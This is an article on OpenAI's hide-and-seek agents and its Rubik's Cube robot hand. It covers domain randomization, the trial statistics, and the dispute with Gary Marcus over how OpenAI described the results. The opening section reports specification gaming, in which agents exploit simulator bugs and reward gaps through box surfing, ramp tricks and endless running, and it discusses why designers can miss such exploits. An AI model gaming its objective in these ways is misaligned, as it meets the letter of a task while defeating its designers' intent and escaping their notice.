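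In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction*, a set of slides for a machine-learning course, Leroy (2020) used the video as a "teaser" before explaining reinforcement learning and the experiment.

AI safety researchers took up the exploits more than the six strategies. They use the term specification gaming for behaviour that meets the literal terms of a task without achieving what its designer intended. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a public list compiled by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, Google's AI company, includes box surfing, the two ramp tricks and the hiders' endless running with a box. A later version, *Goal Misgeneralisation*, gives the intended goal as winning "within the laws of physics" and the agents' actual goal as winning in a physics simulator.

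Box surfing is an odd fit for such a list, because Baker and colleagues also count it as the fifth of their six strategies and so as part of the experiment's success. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) do not discuss hide-and-seek in *Specification gaming*, but they make a distinction that helps explain this. An unexpected way to score is a good sign for someone testing a learning algorithm, because it shows that the algorithm can find solutions, but the same behaviour is a failure for someone who wants a job done in the real world.

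The exploits also had different causes. Endless running came from a gap in the reward, which a penalty closed. Box surfing came from the simulation, and since the seekers did find the hiders, changing the reward for finding them would not have addressed the cause.

Researchers disagree about how much such exploits matter outside a simulator. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a briefing for policymakers, Rudner and Toner (2021) cite surfing on boxes as an example of specification gaming. They argue that exploits of simulator bugs usually become obvious well before anyone uses a system in the real world, and are mainly a problem for engineers. Krakovna and colleagues see the bug as a symptom of a false assumption that the designer made without noticing, and they argue that designers of real systems make such assumptions too. Their example is a traffic management program whose designers assume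 that the road network's software has no security holes.

Anyone watching the hide-and-seek video can see that the seekers are doing something impossible when they surf on boxes. But the people who built the arena did not know it allowed this, and they would not have found out if they had stopped training when they thought the agents had finished learning.

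## The Rubik's Cube hand: a filmed demonstration and the dispute over "solving"

Box surfing depended on a quirk of simulated physics, and a real robot hand that relied on such a quirk might drop what it was holding.

Dactyl is OpenAI's system for controlling a five-fingered hand made by the Shadow Robot Company. In *Learning Dexterity*, a video from July 2018, Dactyl turned a solid block in its palm to match one target position after another. It reached a median of 13 targets per attempt. Three videos from October 2019 show the same type of hand with a Rubik's Cube. The main film explains the project and includes footage of babies, the second shows people interfering with the hand, and the third is an uncut recording of one complete solve.

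### Who, or what, did which part

Kociemba's algorithm, which involves no learning, computed which faces to turn. The researchers split its solution into flips, which bring a different face to the top, and rotations, which turn the top face by 90 degrees. The hand never had to turn a side face, a much harder movement.

Three cameras and a neural network estimated the cube's position and orientation, while a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. Measuring how far each face had turned was harder, because the fingers and palm hide much of the cube. For most experiments OpenAI used a Giiker cube, which has built-in sensors that report the angles of its faces by Bluetooth. The shop version registers only quarter turns, so OpenAI rebuilt the inside to measure angles to within about 5 degrees. The alternative was to track an ordinary cube entirely with the cameras. OpenAI cut a corner from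 each of its centre stickers, because a plain square looks the same after a quarter turn.

The trained policy moved the fingers. It received the estimates and the next target 12.5 times a second and chose a movement for each of 20 joints. In training it gained points for getting closer to the target, gained 5 more for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the cube. Akkaya and colleagues picked the training targets at random, so the policy did not need information about what a solved cube looks like. The training was equivalent to about 13,000 years of practice.

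### Automatic domain randomization

All of that practice took place in simulation. To prepare the 2018 policy for transfer to a real robot, OpenAI had used domain randomization, which varies the simulated friction, weights and other properties from one attempt to the next. People chose the ranges for these properties and adjusted them by hand. If the ranges are too narrow, the policy fails on the real robot, and if they are too wide, it may never learn the task.

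Automatic domain randomization (ADR) sets the ranges during training. Every property starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real robot. In about half of the simulated attempts, ADR picks one property, such as the size of the cube, and fixes it at the upper or lower limit of its current range. It draws the other properties at random from their ranges. After 240 attempts at that limit, ADR averages the number of flips and rotations completed. If the average is 20 or more, it moves the limit outwards by a small step. If the average is 10 or less, it moves the limit back, and otherwise it leaves the limit unchanged. By the end of training, the simulated cube could be from 4.9 to 6.6 cm wide, and gravity could be from about 60% to 140% of normal.

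Akkaya and colleagues summarised the width of the ranges in one number, which they called entropy:

H = (1/d) · Σ log(uᵢ − lᵢ)

Here d is the number of properties, and uᵢ and lᵢ are the upper and lower limits of property i. The best policy reached 0.479, compared with at most −0.569 for the hand-chosen ranges. The difference is 1.048, so a typical range was almost three times as wide (e^1.048 ≈ 2.9).

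OpenAI says this helps because the policy has a memory. No fixed way of moving suits every simulated world, so the policy has to infer each world's properties during the attempt. Tests in simulation support this explanation. Flips took about 1.6 seconds less once the policy had adapted, and slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory. A second network, given the contents of that memory, correctly predicted whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time.

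Akkaya and colleagues' paper does not support the claim in their blog post that ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world". When they improved the simulated hand's tendons and joints to match the real one, the average number of rotations on a simplified cube rose from 4.8 to 14.3. Irpan (2019), who had tried domain randomization in his own work, called this jump pivotal. He concluded that much of the project's progress came from learning how to simulate a Rubik's Cube, and that randomizing friction cannot make up for a force that the simulator leaves out.

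### Ten trials

OpenAI gave each policy ten trials on the real robot. Each trial started from a solved cube, which the hand had to scramble with a fixed sequence of 26 rotations and 17 flips. Each move counted as one success, for a total of 43. Akkaya and colleagues treated scrambling as equivalent to solving because both need the same kinds of movement, and they chose scrambling because a solved cube is easier to set up correctly. If the hand finished the sequence, it continued in reverse until it reached 50 successes. A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or took more than 128 seconds over one step.

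| Policy | Source of face angles | Average successes | Reached half (22) | Reached the whole (43) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks' training | Giiker cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, two weeks | Giiker cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months of training | Giiker cube | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Best ADR policy, months of training | Giiker cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best ADR policy | Cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

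Only the first two rows give a like-for-like comparison of ADR with hand-chosen ranges on the cube, and both policies did badly. The evidence for ADR is stronger on the block, where it averaged 13.3 successes and hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7 after equal training.

For two successes in ten trials, the 95% confidence interval for the hand's true success rate is about 3% to 56%. For no successes in ten, it is 0 to 31%. Full solves alone aren't enough to establish that the sensors helped, since a hand with a true rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. The average number of successes, 26.8 against 12.8, is better evidence that they did.

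Several individual results were also close to the cut-offs. The best policy's scores were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5. One trial fell one step short of the full sequence, and two of the six that reached halfway got no further.

In one video, people tie the hand's fingers together, put a rubber glove on it, cover it with a blanket and poke it with a toy giraffe. Akkaya and colleagues wrote that the hand could still do "multiple face rotations and cube flips" but that they had not quantified these tests. MIT Technology Review went further and reported that the hand had solved the cube while wearing the glove and while being prodded with the giraffe.

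### Marcus's objections

On 19 October 2019 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and head of the company Robust.AI, called OpenAI's blog post misleading and tweeted a list of objections. He did call the work itself impressive. Wiltz (2019), in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, describes the exchange that followed. Marcus set out his case again that year in *An Epidemic of AI Misinformation*, published in The Gradient.

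He disliked the title, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, which OpenAI has kept, and suggested "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" instead. Someone who follows an app's instructions until every face is a single colour has solved the cube in one sense, but few people would say they had learned to solve it.

The title mattered because a separate solver, Kociemba's algorithm, chose the moves. Akkaya and colleagues named the algorithm in the post and explained in a footnote that they had concentrated on perception and dexterity. Irpan noted that the film never mentions it. The narrator says, "We don't tell it how the hand needs to move the cube", which is true of the finger movements but easy to misunderstand. Irpan guessed at once that OpenAI had used a solver, but expected people who saw only the film to be confused.

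Some journalists were misled about what the hand had learned. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI uses new simulation technique to teach a robot* (2019) reported on launch day that the hand had figured out how to unscramble the cube without human instructions. The Washington Post's headline described the hand as learning to solve the cube "on its own — just like a human", and the newspaper later issued a correction. Marcus was therefore right about the effect on the public. The solver hardly matters for robotics, because it makes none of the finger movements easier. Irpan also pointed out that in 2018 other researchers had used reinforcement learning to train a program to find the moves.

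Marcus also complained about the low success rate. OpenAI had disclosed it in the post, which gives both the 60% and the 20% figure twice. OpenAI did not add these figures in response to Marcus. A user of the discussion site MetaFilter (2019) copied the introduction, with both rates, on the day of release, and *I spent $1 billion and all I got was a Rubik's cube* (Boykis, 2019) quoted the sentence giving those rates two weeks later.

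The post's description of the success rates is a bigger problem. The 60% and 20% figures both come from the same ten trials of the same scramble, and 60% is the share that got halfway. But the introduction presents 60% as the hand's general success rate and 20% as its rate on a "maximally difficult" scramble. Most readers would take 60% as the rate for a normal cube, as Irpan did.

The scramble was not especially difficult either. Akkaya and colleagues drew it at random with the World Cube Association's software. It took 26 quarter turns, but only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion positions need that many even when solved by the shortest route, so a random draw would almost never produce one.

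Cubes that need only 15 quarter turns are very rare. The hand has 12 options for the first turn and 11 for each later one if it doesn't immediately undo the last, which gives 12 × 11¹⁴, or about 4.6 quadrillion, sequences of 15 turns. Even with all the shorter sequences added, they could reach fewer than one in 8,000 of the cube's positions. Only three of the ten trials got past 24 successes, so the success rate for a properly scrambled cube was much closer to 20% than to 60%.

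Marcus's strongest point concerned the sensors. The post lists the Giiker cube in a table of prototypes described as "stepping stones" towards an ordinary Rubik's Cube. It does not mention that both success rates came from the Giiker cube, or that the rates with cameras alone were 20% and zero. A footnote calls the cut stickers "the only modification we made", which is true of the ordinary cube but not of the Giiker cube. Irpan accepted the use of a solver but objected to this. Before reading the paper, he had assumed that the cameras were also tracking the faces.

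Marcus also objected that the skill was narrow. In The Gradient, he asked whether a Rubik's Cube system would work for opening bottles, and how much retraining it would need. OpenAI had written that training a hand for such complex tasks "lays the foundation for general-purpose robots". Marcin Andrychowicz of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that he was confident the method could train robots for tasks involving several objects or soft objects. The paper covers two tasks, the block and the cube, with a separately trained policy for each.

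Roboticists shared this doubt. Dmitry Berenson of the University of Michigan told MIT Technology Review that these were "isolated tasks", each of which had taken a huge amount of engineering. Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who had commented on drafts of the post and paper, told Wired that the work was not total hype, but that people would see the video and wrongly expect the hand to shuffle cards next.

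### The replies

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI and its head of robotics, answered Marcus point by point on Twitter. He said that OpenAI also had results without the sensors, but that these were weaker because of the vision system, which he thought could improve. When Marcus wrote that the success rate for a full scramble without sensors was zero, Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary."

OpenAI's published results support Marcus. In ten trials with cameras alone, the hand's best attempt ended after 31 of the 43 steps. Zaremba gave no grounds for disagreeing in the exchange that Wiltz quotes. He may have been thinking of a successful attempt outside those trials, or have meant that ten failures do not prove a success rate of exactly zero.

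Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 21 October that he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web. Marcus replied that he was stating facts and had been challenging hype for 30 years, well before he had a book to sell.

On Reddit's machine-learning forum, the most popular comment called Marcus's summary "much more misleading than the blog post". That complaint is fair about the solver and the low success rate, since someone who read only the summary might think OpenAI had concealed them. It is not fair about the sensors, because readers of the post alone could not have known that the success rates depended on them. Greg Brockman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI was contacting news outlets to correct inaccurate stories.

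Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the result interesting but was more concerned with how OpenAI published its work. He objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading research. According to Liang and Kurenkov, one reason for the wave of coverage was that OpenAI tended to show its work to journalists before most other researchers saw it, so that articles could appear on the day of the announcement. Outside experts who had not seen the paper in advance could correct a misleading story only after it had spread.

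### After the demonstration

In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus later described the system as a hybrid of a conventional algorithm and a learned skill, a combination he had long recommended. From this point of view, the solver that made OpenAI's title misleading was a good design choice. In *About that OpenAI breakthrough*, he returned to the hand as an example of a supposed breakthrough that OpenAI had oversold.

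OpenAI gave up robotics research in October 2020, a year after releasing the film. The decision became public in July 2021, when Zaremba discussed it on a podcast. He said AI made very fast progress wherever there was plenty of data, but robotics had too little. In 2019, Irpan had described one possible future for the field in which ever more simulated practice would be enough, and another in which simulation would only prepare robots to learn from real-world data. Zaremba's explanation fits the second better, although OpenAI had trained the hand entirely in simulation to avoid needing such data. The company has since returned to robotics, and in January 2025 it was advertising for engineers to design robot hardware.
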